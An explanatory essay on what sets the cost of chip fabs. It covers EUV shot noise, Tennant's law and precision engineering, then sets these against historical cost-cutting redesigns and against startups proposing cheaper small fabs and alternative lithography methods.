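A spot of 10 by 10 nanometres receives about 2,000 photons. If the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, absorbs a fifth of them, the spot absorbs 400 photons on average. The exact number varies because photons arrive independently of each other, and engineers call this variation shot noise. The number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the typical variation is the square root of the average. Here that is 20 photons, or 5%.

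To halve the variation to 2.5%, the spot must absorb 1,600 photons, which takes four times the dose. If the light source is no brighter, each exposure takes four times as long and the machine processes about a quarter as many wafers. The owner then needs about four machines for the same output, which raises the fab's capital cost.

Older lithography machines suffered less from this because they used deep ultraviolet light, whose photons carry much less energy. For the same absorbed energy, EUV light causes one-fourteenth as many events in the resist, so its random variation is nearly four times as large. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) describes two of the effects visible on the wafer: rough line edges and occasional missing features.

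A missing feature can ruin a chip, so the rare extremes matter more than the typical variation. Mack, in *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, works out how many events a spot needs. Let N be the average number of events, and suppose the spot fails to print when the actual number falls below a fraction k of N. If failures may occur only at m standard deviations below the average, then

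N − m√N = kN, so N = (m ÷ (1 − k))²

For one failure in a billion, m is 6. If a spot still prints with half the intended events, N must be at least 144. At that failure rate, a layer with one spot for each of the AMD chip's 9.9 billion transistors would still have about ten bad spots. Raising m to 7 cuts the failures to about one in a trillion and raises N only to 196. Tightening the tolerance raises N much more. If a spot needs 80% of the intended events to print properly, N rises from 144 to 900 with m at 6.

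*Quantum electrodynamical formulation of photochemical acid generation* (2021) derives shot noise from quantum mechanics, and with ordinary light no improvement in the machine can remove it. But present practice is some way from the limit. A resist that absorbed every photon would cut the variation in the 10-nanometre spot to 2.2% at the same dose, or keep it at 5% with a fifth of the dose. Random variation in the composition of the resist's molecules adds to the shot noise. If that variation were also 5%, the total would be about 7%. More uniform molecules could remove most of the chemical variation, and a superhuman chemist might make quick progress on them.

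The wavelength of extreme ultraviolet light is not yet the obstacle to printing smaller features. ASML's standard machines print features down to 13 nanometres, and the High NA model reaches 8. Researchers have reached 5 nanometres with the same kind of light (*Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution*, 2024), but they did it by making beams interfere with each other, which produces regular stripes over a small area rather than the irregular pattern of a circuit.

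### Tennant's law

The alternative to printing a whole pattern at once is to draw it with a beam, one spot at a time. This is called direct writing, and it needs no mask and no giant mirrors. It is also extremely slow. In the mid-1990s, Donald Tennant surveyed a wide range of lithography methods and found that their speed fell steeply as their features became finer:

A = k × R⁵

Here A is the area a tool can pattern in a second, R is the size of the smallest feature it can make, and k is a constant (not the k above) that depends on the state of technology. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* puts k at about 4.3 in 1995, with lengths in nanometres. At that value, a tool would need 19 days to pattern one 300-millimetre wafer with 100-nanometre features, and 5,200 years with 10-nanometre features.

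Two of the five powers come from geometry, because halving the width of the spots means writing four times as many. Mack explains the other three by counting events, as before. Each spot is a small volume of resist that needs a fixed number of events to print reliably, however small it is. A volume half as wide, half as long and half as deep catches an eighth as many events from the same beam in the same time, so the beam must stay on it eight times as long. Writing four times as many spots, with eight times as long on each, takes 32 times as long in total.

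Tennant's law began as an observation about tools of the 1990s. By Mack's argument, it should hold when random variation limits the process and nobody can make the beam more intense. Conventional lithography did not follow the law for decades, because its machines printed about 100 billion spots at once and their lamps and lasers were bright enough that random variation hardly mattered. Between 1980 and 2015, the price of a lithography machine rose from $0.5 million to $50 million, but its speed also rose a hundredfold, so the cost of printing a given area stayed about the same. Features became 40 times finer, so the cost of printing one spot fell more than a thousandfold.

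Mack wrote before chipmakers used EUV machines for mass production, and he expected them to bring that escape to an end. If features shrink to 0.6 of their former size, as he thought High NA machines might allow, the light source must be 4.6 times as intense to keep the same speed. The consequences for capital cost are large. A High NA machine costs about twice as much as a standard one and can print 2.8 times as many spots in the same area. At equal speed, the capital cost per spot would fall by 28%. If the source stayed the same and the speed fell by a factor of 4.6, the cost per spot would instead more than triple. (A chipmaker might still buy the machine, because a standard one needs several exposures to print such fine features.)

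ASML has since made its light sources much stronger. ASML (2023) reported 185 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules in a demonstration, and planned at least 220 for the next model, which it has since delivered. In April 2025 it demonstrated the first 1,000-watt EUV source, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Intel said in September 2026 that it had processed more than a million wafers with High NA tools and that the machines already met standards for speed and reliability, according to Reuters. Mack was right that chipmakers would need more light, but engineers have so far been able to supply it.

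Very little light has to reach the wafers. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a whole wafer receives about 21 joules per exposure, so 220 wafers an hour receive an average of 1.3 watts. Most of the light is lost before it gets there. It bounces off about eleven mirrors, according to Winston, who writes the newsletter *Frontier*, and each reflects at most 70% of it, which leaves at most about 2%. A machine with fewer mirrors would waste much less. Several projects are trying to build one or to replace the optics altogether, but they would all still need enough events in each spot.

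### Mirrors, vibration, heat and dust

Glass and air absorb EUV light, so EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses and keep them in a vacuum. The mirrors must be extremely smooth, because a bump of even a nanometre would shift the reflected light by a noticeable part of its 13.5-nanometre wavelength. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, if a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be 1 millimetre tall. ZEISS, which makes the mirrors, gives 0.1 millimetres. On a mirror 1 metre across, ZEISS's figure scales down to roughly 0.1 nanometres, or 100 picometres, which is closer to ASML's own statement that its largest mirrors are smooth to within tens of picometres.

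This requirement comes fairly directly from the wavelength, so any design that forms an image with EUV mirrors needs surfaces about this good. The requirements for floors and air depend much more on how engineers choose to build the machine and the plant.

A fab floor that meets the strictest vibration limit, 3.12 micrometres per second, still moves about 50 nanometres to either side if it shakes ten times a second. That is several times the width of the features being printed, so the lithography machine has to cancel the remaining motion. It also has to cope with its own motion. According to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*, the tables that carry the wafers float on magnets and accelerate at up to 7 g, while the mask accelerates in the opposite direction at 15 g. Physically, the wafer and the image of the mask only have to stay aligned with each other, and both can move relative to the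 ground.

Heat reduces precision because materials expand. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so a 300-millimetre wafer that warms by a thousandth of a degree becomes 0.8 nanometres wider. The light also warms the mirrors, each of which absorbs at least 30% of the light that hits it. A stronger source reduces shot noise, but it also heats the mirrors more, and the added distortion makes it harder to keep the image sharp.

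Dust control may offer the most room for savings. A particle the size of a virus is wider than several circuit features combined, and no calculation can restore a circuit it has blocked. But only the wafer's surface has to be clean. A one-centimetre layer of air above a wafer has a volume of 0.7 litres. For a fab with 150,000 wafers in progress (three months' worth at 50,000 a month), these layers total about 100 cubic metres. A cleanroom hall of 20,000 square metres with a 5-metre ceiling holds a thousand times as much air. Chipmakers already use sealed pods to keep the air around wafers clean as they move, but they still keep the whole hall clean, partly because people have to enter it to service the machines.

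### Correcting errors instead of preventing them

A machine can be precise without precise parts if it can measure its errors and cancel them. Suppose a table always stops 100 nanometres too far to the left. If a sensor detects this, the control software can aim 100 nanometres further to the right, and the remaining error depends on the quality of the sensor, not the table.

ASML relies heavily on this. Its sensors measure the wafer's position 20,000 times a second, to within about 60 picometres, which is less than the width of a silicon atom. The software also has to predict the wafer table's motion, because at 5 g, acceleration alone moves the table about 60 nanometres between measurements. Thousands of small motors, or actuators, adjust the lenses and mirrors as they warm up. ASML says that AI models can improve precision further by calculating how outside disturbances affect a wafer.

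This approach should suit a builder with superhuman engineering very well. Better prediction could replace stiff frames, deep foundations and some of the temperature control, and the computing power and data it requires might cost such a builder little. But the sensor must measure more finely than the tolerance, and the error must not change faster than the machine can respond. Shot noise meets neither condition, because each spot varies independently and nobody knows the result until the photons have landed. An inspection machine could find the bad spots afterwards, but it would need time and particles of its own to examine billions of spots.

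So far, correction has not made lithography machines cheap. ASML has used it mainly to print finer features at higher speed, and the sensors and actuators it requires are among the 100,000 parts. It is unclear how much an EUV machine would cost if its designers used the same methods to reach today's precision with the simplest possible hardware. No company seems to have had much reason to find out, since customers have been willing to pay for finer features.

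A related worry is that precise machines can only come from machines that are more precise still. If that were true, nobody could have made the first one. Nineteenth-century machinists had a simple way around it when they needed a flat metal plate and had no flat plate to compare it with. They took three rough plates and rubbed them against each other in pairs, removing the high spots each time. Two plates alone may end up curved, because a hollow in one can match a bulge in the other. With three plates this is impossible. Let a, b and c be the height of each plate's surface above a perfect plane at some point. If every pair fits together, then

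a = −b, b = −c and a = −c

The first two equations give a = c, and adding the third makes all three heights zero. The machinists also had to rotate the plates between rounds to remove any twist. The flatness came from the procedure, so the tools at the start could be quite crude.

Mirror makers do something similar. They measure the surface, find the places that are too high, and wear them down with a beam of ions. The beam doesn't need atomic accuracy. If it removes a tenth of a nanometre per second, an operator who controls its timing to a tenth of a second controls the depth to a hundredth of a nanometre. Measurement is the difficult part. For the High NA mirrors, ZEISS uses a measuring device that weighs about 150 tons and stands in a vacuum chamber, and each mirror has to be measured several times during production.

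A builder could work on hundreds of mirrors at once if it had enough measuring devices. Each mirror would still have to go through its rounds of measuring and polishing one after another, so to finish the first mirror sooner, the builder would have to use faster or fewer rounds.

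## When redesign has cut the cost of plants and machines, and when it has not

Raw materials make up only a few percent of a fab's cost, which leaves plenty of room for cheaper designs, but that doesn't mean anyone can find them. Some evidence on whether they can comes from other industries where engineers have redesigned an expensive plant or machine.

Powell, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *The capital intensity of photovoltaics manufacturing*, calculate what a factory costs by adding up its process steps, each with its machines and its share of the building. Written as capital intensity, the sum is

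K = P₁ ÷ Q₁ + P₂ ÷ Q₂ + P₃ ÷ Q₃ + …

P is the price of the machine for each step, including its share of the building, and Q is the number of products the machine handles in a year. Suppose a line has three steps, and each needs a $1 million machine that handles 100,000 products a year. Each step adds $10 to K, so K is $30. Removing a step lowers K to $20, while doubling the speed of one machine lowers it to $25.

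Glassmakers used to cast rough plates and then grind and polish both sides. In the float process, molten glass spreads over a bath of molten tin and comes out flat, so the plant needs no grinders. The industry took about 80 years, from the 1880s to the 1950s, to move from separate steps to this single line.

Faster machines have usually come sooner. Gillette tripled its razor output in the 1990s by replacing machines that stop and start with machines that move continuously. Solar cell makers found that running one type of furnace at lower pressure let it handle nearly twice as many wafers and let them skip a later step that removed a damaged layer.

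Engineers can also merge parts, as Tesla did when it cast the rear underbody of a car instead of having robots weld it from about 70 pieces. They can relax a requirement, for example by designing a solar cell that tolerates more defects, so the plant can use cheaper machines and dirtier rooms. They can standardise, and make parts themselves when suppliers overcharge.

The buyer of a better machine keeps only part of the saving. Powell and colleagues point out that toolmakers tend to price a machine by the value it produces, as ASML does with its faster EUV machines.

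### Falcon 9

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is probably the best-documented case of a large saving. The figures cover the cost of developing a rocket, not building a factory, but a company has to pay both costs before it can sell anything.

SpaceX spent about $300 million on developing Falcon 9, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed some of the technology. NASA verified these costs, according to the NASA analyst Zapata, in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. NASA had also used its own cost model to estimate what such a rocket should cost. The estimates in NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) differ widely:

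| Estimate | Cost | Compared with $390 million |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's usual approach | $3,977 million | 10.2 times |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million | 4.3 times |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | $1,383 million | 3.5 times |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | $443 million | 1.1 times |

Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears any overrun.

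A claim that SpaceX cut costs tenfold relies on the first row. NASA's staff revised their inputs after visiting SpaceX. They had underestimated how much hardware came from Falcon 1 or off the shelf, and had counted some of the structure as electronics. The revised estimates were much lower, even though they covered two test rockets instead of one.

The last two rows describe the same rocket, so better engineering can't explain the difference between them. About half of the $940 million gap exists because the fixed-price estimate leaves out the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for surprises. The rest reflects assumptions about how the project is run, such as less government oversight, stable requirements and leaner management. The model was also a weak benchmark because NASA's database for it contained no commercial projects.

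NASA found it difficult to determine why the actual cost was so low. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its economical use of infrastructure and its short supply chain. It estimated that subcontracting a dollar's worth of work cost $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. Musk likewise argued in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* that making parts in-house let the company control most of its costs.

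Under the same NASA program, Orbital developed the Antares rocket and the Cygnus cargo ship, while SpaceX developed Falcon 9 and the Dragon capsule. Zapata's figures add up to about $1.2 billion for Orbital's pair and $1.0 billion for SpaceX's, in 2017 dollars. Orbital bought much of its rocket from others, including old Soviet engines. The comparison somewhat favors Orbital because Antares is smaller than Falcon 9, but it still suggests that the form of the contract mattered at least as much as making parts in-house.

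The price of a launch also depends on what the customer gets. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) puts the cost of reaching low orbit at $54,500 per kilogram with the Space Shuttle and $2,720 with Falcon 9, a twentyfold fall. But the Shuttle also carried a crew and could bring large objects back. For cargo delivered to the International Space Station, Zapata gives $272,000 per kilogram with the Shuttle and about $89,000 with SpaceX, only a threefold fall.

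Other savings came from how the government bought launches. Sousa (2025) links the lower cost of American military launches after 2013 to steady production, long-term commitments and competition.

SpaceX took about five years to develop Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010. It saved money through engineering choices such as using nearly the same engine on both stages. The evidence suggests that better organisation and a simpler rocket together cut the cost to a third or a quarter of a traditional project's, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

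### Steel mini-mills

An integrated steel mill starts with ore and coal. Its ovens turn the coal into coke, a blast furnace uses the coke to turn the ore into iron, and another furnace turns the iron into steel. The mill then casts the steel into thick slabs and rolls them into sheet. A mini-mill skips making coke and iron by melting scrap in an electric furnace.

Mini-mills at first mainly made simple products such as reinforcing bars. In 1989 the American company Nucor opened a mill in Crawfordsville, Indiana, that combined electric furnaces with a way of casting much thinner slabs. Thin slabs need less rolling, so the mill could make sheet steel with fewer machines.

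Nucor planned to spend $2.7 billion on a sheet mill with a capacity of three million tons a year, or $900 per ton of yearly capacity, according to Cowden (2021), in *Nucor to Build $2.7 Billion Sheet Mill to Serve Auto, Midwest*. There is no current American price for an integrated mill to compare this with, because no company has built one from scratch in the country since the 1960s. The older firms' choices are more informative. A week before Nucor's announcement, the integrated steelmaker US Steel said it would build a $3 billion mill of the same size, also with electric furnaces, according to Argus Media's *Nucor to build new 3mn st/yr sheet mill in US*.

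The $900 leaves out some of the capital that the steel requires. Steel Market Update (2021) explains that sheet mills need scrap with few impurities or fresh iron. Nucor makes more than 4.5 million tonnes of such iron a year at separate plants in Louisiana and Trinidad. The scrap also began as ore that a blast furnace turned into iron. An industry that doubled its stock of steel every year or two would soon run short of old steel to melt and have to pay for ironmaking plants again.

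Nucor also tried to remove most of the next step, rolling, with its Castrip process, which casts molten steel directly into thin strip. Industrial Information Resources' *Nucor hopes new casting technology is the wave of the future* describes a $150 million plant at Crawfordsville, due to start in May 2002, that might begin a new age of small mills. The line had a capacity of 500,000 tons a year, so it cost about $300 per ton of annual capacity, although it could use an existing site and its services.

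The Castrip process removed an expensive step and made steel for years, but it did not replace ordinary thin-slab casting. Nucor idled its Crawfordsville line in 2020 and kept only a second line, in Arkansas, running on a limited basis (Cowden 2021, *Nucor Moves Castrip Business to Arkansas after Idling Indiana Mill*).

Successful redesigns also spread slowly. In Fastmarkets' *SSS 2020* (2020), the head of a mini-mill company remarks that capital-intensive steel plants "tend to linger" and predicts that the remaining integrated mills will close. He had an interest in saying so, but some integrated mills were still running 31 years after Crawfordsville opened. An owner who has already paid for an old plant will keep it open as long as it covers its running costs. A builder that needs new capacity anyway can adopt the better design at once.

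### Solar and battery factories

Solar panels are a closer comparison for chips, since most panels also start as silicon wafers. Powell and colleagues estimated that in 2014 an American factory that turned purified silicon into finished panels cost $0.68 per watt of yearly capacity, or $1.01 with the plant that purifies the silicon. At that rate, a complete factory for 2 gigawatts of panels a year would have cost about $2 billion.

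As an extreme case, they imagined a factory making a terawatt of solar panels a year, which would have cost about $1 trillion. By 2024 the world's factories together had passed that capacity, according to NREL, a US government laboratory.

They did so with much less capital per watt. PV Tech's *Solar PV capex trending at US$9 billion annually* (2019) reports that spending on factories for wafers, cells and panels stayed at about $9 billion a year from 2017 to 2019 because new plants in China needed less investment. At the 2014 cost, $9 billion would have bought only 13 gigawatts of new manufacturing capacity a year. World manufacturing capacity grew by an average of about 85 gigawatts a year between 2013 and 2024, though much of that growth came after 2019.

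In 2014, a solar panel factory's capital and maintenance accounted for $0.19 of a sustainable panel price of $0.85 per watt, or 22%. In 2023 and 2024, panels sold for $0.10 to $0.15 per watt. If capital and maintenance still made up 22% of the price, they came to 2 or 3 cents per watt, a fall of roughly six- to ninefold.

Part of that fall comes from a change of country. The 2014 figures are for an American factory, while most panels now come from China. The International Energy Agency's *Surging investment in manufacturing of clean energy technologies is supporting economic growth*, which draws on data from more than 750 plants, finds that solar, wind and battery factories cost 70% to 130% more to build in the United States and Europe than in China. Dividing the fall by two to adjust for location leaves about a three- to fourfold fall over a decade.

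Scale and state support explain some of what remains. The largest expansions announced in early 2023 were for 20 to 30 gigawatts each in China and 1 to 3 gigawatts each in the United States and Europe, according to Climate Energy Finance (2023). The IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains* credits Chinese industrial policy with enabling this scale and supporting steady innovation. The policy also led to too many factories. Clean Investment Monitor describes severe overcapacity in China, where investment in clean-technology manufacturing fell by 70% between 2023 and 2025. Some panels probably sold for less than they cost to make, in which case their price understates the capital used to make them.

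Solar panels turned 16% of sunlight into electricity in 2014, and good panels now turn about 22%. Because of this engineering gain, the same area of wafers, and much of the equipment that processes it, yields nearly 1.4 times as many watts. Faster machines were probably a further engineering gain, but the published figures don't isolate their effect.

By the IEA's ratios, a battery factory that costs $1 billion in China would cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the United States or Europe. Chinese and Western plants make very similar cells, so a less demanding product can't explain the gap. Low wages can't explain all of it either, since plants in India cost 20% to 30% more than in China even though Indian wages are lower.

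Experience and suppliers seem to matter a great deal. EVMagz quotes the IEA's view that fierce competition in China has squeezed profit margins while raising manufacturing efficiency and yields. Higher yields reduce the capital needed per unit of output in a battery plant, as they do in a fab. Balkan Green Energy News' *Battery manufacturing capacity set to triple within five years* reports a shortage of specialised workers and a weak supply chain in Europe. S&P Global (2025) also reports higher costs and slow permits in western Europe.

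Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, went bankrupt after raising billions of dollars. It had bought modern machines, many of them from Asia, but for years its main plant produced only a small fraction of its planned output. A plant that runs at a tenth of its capacity has ten times the planned capital cost per unit of output, even if its owner got a good price on the machines.

### When costs rose instead

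Nuclear power is the standard example of costs that rise with experience. France built dozens of reactors from the 1970s to the 1990s, and the construction cost per kilowatt rose even though they were built for a single utility using a few standard designs, which should have been ideal for cutting costs. Estimates of the increase range from less than a doubling to more than a tripling. The causes include larger, more complex reactors and stricter safety requirements.

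The American company Westinghouse later tried to reverse this with a simpler reactor, the AP1000. In an emergency, gravity and natural circulation cool the core instead of powered pumps. Westinghouse advertised that the plant would have half as many safety valves as a conventional one and a third fewer pumps, and it planned to assemble large sections in factories.

The design of the AP1000 reactor used several of the methods that had worked elsewhere. But the first two completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion, and started up about seven years late. Construction had begun before the detailed design was finished. The factory-made sections arrived late and often had defects, and the builders lacked the skills of an earlier generation. China built the same design for much less, but also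 finished years late.

The reactor did need fewer parts, as Westinghouse had promised, but the savings were spent on redoing work, proving to regulators that each part met its specification, and paying thousands of people and the interest on loans while work stood still. An AI that checked every drawing before construction could have prevented much of this, but it would have had less influence over the rules that made each change slow.

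Tesla had a similar experience with automation. For the Model 3, it installed far more robots and conveyors than car plants normally use, and aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. It reached that rate only in mid-2018, after it had removed a complex conveyor system and added a simpler line in a tent with more workers. Musk, its chief executive, admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake.

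One of the robots placed mats of glass fibre on the battery pack and kept failing to pick them up. Musk later recalled that his engineers spent a long time improving the robot before they found that the car didn't need the mats. The noise team had thought they were for fire protection, and the battery team had thought they were for reducing noise. An engineer who understood the whole car would have removed this useless step instead of trying to automate it, and this kind of understanding is one of the likelier advantages of a superhuman designer.

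### Hardware that software has designed

Engineers have begun to build and test hardware that software designed with little human help. In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 fired a small 3D-printed rocket engine designed by its program Noyron. The company says the design took less than two weeks. The engine worked in its first test, at a British test firm's site, and produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust. Noyron uses physical formulas and design rules that human engineers wrote into it, so its work is closer to fast expert work than to superhuman engineering.

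Researchers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton used deep learning to design wireless chips and published measurements of the finished circuits at the end of 2024. The software worked backward from the required performance and produced irregular shapes that human designers would be unlikely to draw. Some of these circuits performed very well, but the software also proposed designs that didn't work, which people had to find and reject.

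Both results are early, and the teams tested whether the hardware worked, not whether it made a plant cheaper. The Princeton chips are more relevant because they suggest that good designs exist outside the range people normally consider, but the chips still had to be made in an ordinary fab.

### How much slack there is

After we allow for differences in location, product and accounting, costs fell by a factor of about three or four in the best of these cases. Human teams achieved these savings, mostly over five to ten years, so they indicate how much waste ordinary competent people can find. A much better engineer could presumably find more.

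But we know about Falcon 9 and the mini-mills because they succeeded. Rocketplane Kistler, a third company in the same NASA program, received early funding but never delivered a rocket.

Powell and colleagues partly avoid this bias because in 2015 they listed promising ways to cut the cost of solar factories, before anyone knew which would succeed. One was to grow wafers directly from gas or molten silicon, without sawing. Another was to print solar cells, which they estimated might need only $0.06 of cell-making equipment per watt of yearly capacity. A decade later, nearly all panels still use sawn silicon wafers. The industry even moved away from a cheaper way of growing the silicon, which would have saved about 10% of the capital, because it produced less efficient cells. Costs fell sharply mainly because manufacturers made many improvements to the existing process and used it at enormous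 scale.

Rocket building may also have had more waste to cut than chip-making does. Rocket builders on cost-plus contracts had little reason to save money, whereas chipmakers have competed for decades to get more transistors out of each dollar of equipment. But chipmakers have done this mostly by printing finer features, not by simplifying their machines.

In a fab, the saving also depends on how much of the plant a builder can redesign. If redesign cut the cost of four-fifths of the plant threefold and left the rest unchanged, the total cost would fall 2.1-fold. If it cut the cost of the same four-fifths tenfold, the total would fall 3.6-fold, and the unchanged parts would make up more than 70% of the remaining cost.

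## Ways to build a simpler and cheaper fab

Several companies say they can make chips with much cheaper plants. Most of their proposals change only one part of the fab, so each can save at most what that part costs. Sacra's *Substrate*, a profile from an investor-research site, puts lithography at about $25 billion of a $100 billion market for wafer-processing equipment, close to SemiAnalysis's 22%. The table applies that share to a $20 billion fab where equipment is three-quarters of the cost. It assumes deposition and etching take 45% of the equipment budget, the middle of the range given earlier.

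| Part of the fab | Cost | Cost of the fab if this part were free |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition and etching machines | $6.75 billion | $13.25 billion |
| Inspection, cleaning, doping and other machines | $4.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Lithography machines | $3.75 billion | $16.25 billion |
| Building services (air, exhaust, water) | $3.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Rest of the building | $1.7 billion | $18.3 billion |

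Making lithography free would cut the cost by only 19%, which is the standard objection to startups that hope to make chips cheap by replacing ASML's machines. The startups reasonably reply that a better printer could also make some of the deposition and etching unnecessary.

### Keeping the wafer clean instead of the building

In January 2026 Musk bet that Tesla would have a 2 nm fab where he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar. 3DTested's *Elon Musk wants to build a dirty fab* quotes his explanation that the fab would keep its wafers isolated the entire time. The hall around them could then be an ordinary room.

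Chipmakers already protect wafers from the air in the hall by carrying them in sealed pods. A small enclosure at each machine keeps the air clean while a robot arm takes the wafer out of its pod. The cleanliness of the hall matters when something breaks the seal, such as a leak in a pod or a technician opening a machine to repair it.

In *Terafab is bullshit*, the newsletter writer damnang2 objects that one breath releases millions of particles and a cigar releases billions, along with organic vapours that degrade EUV mirrors. The vapours are the more serious problem because filters and seals stop particles fairly well, but single molecules can pass through particle filters and seep into plastic pods. The mirrors sit in a vacuum, so the vapours would have to enter with the wafers or during repairs.

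Hornbeck (2026), in *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers*, expects sealed carriers and local airflow to shrink the ultra-clean area but not replace it, because leading-edge wafers also need stable temperature and humidity. She cites an estimate that each square foot of production cleanroom needs about 50 square feet of supporting infrastructure. In an Intel fab, three of the four levels support the fourth, so that estimate seems too high for a typical plant, although the support does take up more space than the cleanroom.

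The possible saving is modest. The $3.3 billion of building services includes water purification and exhaust, which the process needs regardless of how clean the hall is. If half of that sum pays for cleaning the hall's air, eliminating that expense would make the fab 8% cheaper. Better pods and enclosures would offset some of the saving.

If robots did the repairs in a fully automated fab, the builder could leave out the gowning rooms and much of the airflow, and clean the air only around machines that were open.

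Nobody has publicly tested a 2 nm process in a dirty hall. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Tesla SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, Terafab will license Intel's 14A process and open in 2028. Intel developed that process in conventional cleanrooms, so changing the cleanroom would add another risk to a project that already has many. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, points out that Tesla has never employed people to run EUV machines and is only now recruiting them.

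### Fabs the size of a room

Keeping only the wafers clean, in an ordinary room, already works on a very small scale. A group at the Japanese research institute AIST developed the Minimal Fab, a set of narrow machines that process wafers half an inch across. A sealed shuttle carries one wafer at a time from machine to machine, so the room doesn't need to be a cleanroom. The developers aimed for a complete line at about 500 million yen, roughly a thousandth of the cost of a large fab. Researchers have made working circuits on these machines, but with features around half a micrometre wide, far coarser than those on a modern processor.

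The line is cheap partly because it produces so little. A 300-millimetre wafer has 576 times the area of a half-inch wafer, so a small machine that takes a minute per wafer would need 9.6 hours to process the area that a large lithography machine exposes in 16 seconds. To match the large machine's capital cost per unit of area processed, the small machine would have to cost less than a two-thousandth as much.

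InchFab, an American startup, uses four-inch wafers. TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* gives a price of $5 million to $15 million for a complete system about the size of a shipping container. The founder, Mitchell Hsing, says that small chambers make pumps, valves and gas controls easier to manage. He also argues that the cost of a chip depends more on how busy the machines are than on wafer size.

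A new fab in Singapore offers a test of that argument. VSMC spent $7.8 billion on the plant, which will process 44,000 wafers a month, according to The Business Times' *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore*. That is about $14,800 per wafer of annual capacity, for fairly old kinds of chips. A $10 million InchFab system would have the same capital cost per unit of wafer area if it processed about 17 four-inch wafers a day. That seems achievable for simple devices with few steps, and Hsing says his prices are often competitive with those of older foundries for industrial and aerospace work. He accepts that lithography is his main limitation, in both feature size and speed.

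The most ambitious small-fab company is Fab2, which the chip designer Jim Keller and the engineer Sam Zeloof founded in 2022 as Atomic Semi. As a teenager, Zeloof had made chips with 300-nanometre features in his parents' garage. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (2026) describes Fab2's plan to make every part in-house, including the pumps and valves, and assemble them into machines and then complete fabs. This would remove the margins of several tiers of suppliers. It would also allow fabs to be mass-produced, which can never be done with large fabs.

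Fab2 has published little evidence of progress. It says it has a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin and a 30,000-square-foot factory in nearby Lockhart. 商傳媒's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the *Austin American-Statesman*, says state records show only a $3.9 million warehouse conversion covering about 13,600 square feet. Lockhart's economic development director says the company has no plant there. Simplify, a job site, reports that Fab2 raised $500 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.7 billion, and that it has disclosed neither its yields nor the number of fabs shipped.

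Fab2's machines write patterns with an electron beam. They can produce a prototype in hours, but Tom's Hardware notes that one patterning step on a small chip can take far longer than an EUV machine needs for a whole wafer. Fab2 could therefore speed up experiments for a much larger industry without being a cheap way to make chips in volume.

### Many electron beams, or one stamp

Electron beams can draw very fine lines without a mask, and Tennant's law describes how quickly a single beam slows down as the lines get finer. The obvious remedy is to use many beams. To see how many, suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre and the pattern covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer, whose area is 707 square centimetres. (The dose is a round number for a fine-grained resist.) Then

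charge per wafer = 100 × 707 × ½ ≈ 35,000 microcoulombs

To deliver that in 16 seconds, the pace of an EUV machine, the beams must carry about 2 milliamperes in total. Electrons repel each other, so a strong beam spreads out and blurs the pattern. If each column, the stack of lenses that focuses a beam, can carry one microampere without too much blur, the machine needs about 2,000 columns. They must all stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

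A Russian team says its source with many cathodes would expose a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production*. That would be a 4,000-fold improvement, but matching one EUV machine would still take 19 of these machines. If the EUV machine costs $200 million, each of the 19 would have to cost less than $11 million for the set to be cheaper. The team has built and tested the source, but not a complete machine.

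The American company Multibeam sells machines with several columns and has chosen an easier market, the connections between chips inside a package. These connections are much wider than the features of a transistor, so the beams can write them far more quickly. Multibeam (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for $140 million to develop ways of making them.

Nanoimprint lithography avoids the speed problem by copying. A machine presses a patterned stamp into a liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp off. An electron beam may take many hours to write the stamp, but the stamp can then print many thousands of copies. The shape of the stamp sets the finest detail on the wafer, so photon counts no longer limit it.

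Nanoimprint is difficult because the stamp touches the wafer. A speck of dust between them can damage both, and a defect in the stamp appears in every copy. The stamp's pattern also has to be the same size as the circuit's, whereas the pattern on an EUV mask can be four times larger, so the stamp's maker has to work four times more finely. The Japanese company Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine since 2023 and rates it for lines 14 nanometres wide.

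The largest recent claim comes from the Chinese startup Prinano, which says that nanoimprint cuts its production costs by 90%. Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*, reports that Prinano has made photonic chips on eight-inch wafers. Photonic chips guide light instead of switching current, and they usually have wider features and fewer layers to align than processors. Because of these differences, the 90% figure may be weak evidence about the cost of making AI chips, even if it is accurate.

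### X-rays

The American startup Substrate wants to print chip patterns with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than extreme ultraviolet light. A particle accelerator produces the X-rays, and the company says its machine can print each layer of an advanced chip in a single exposure. Substrate raised $100 million in October 2025 at a valuation of more than $1 billion. It plans to run the machines in its own fabs, which would compete with TSMC.

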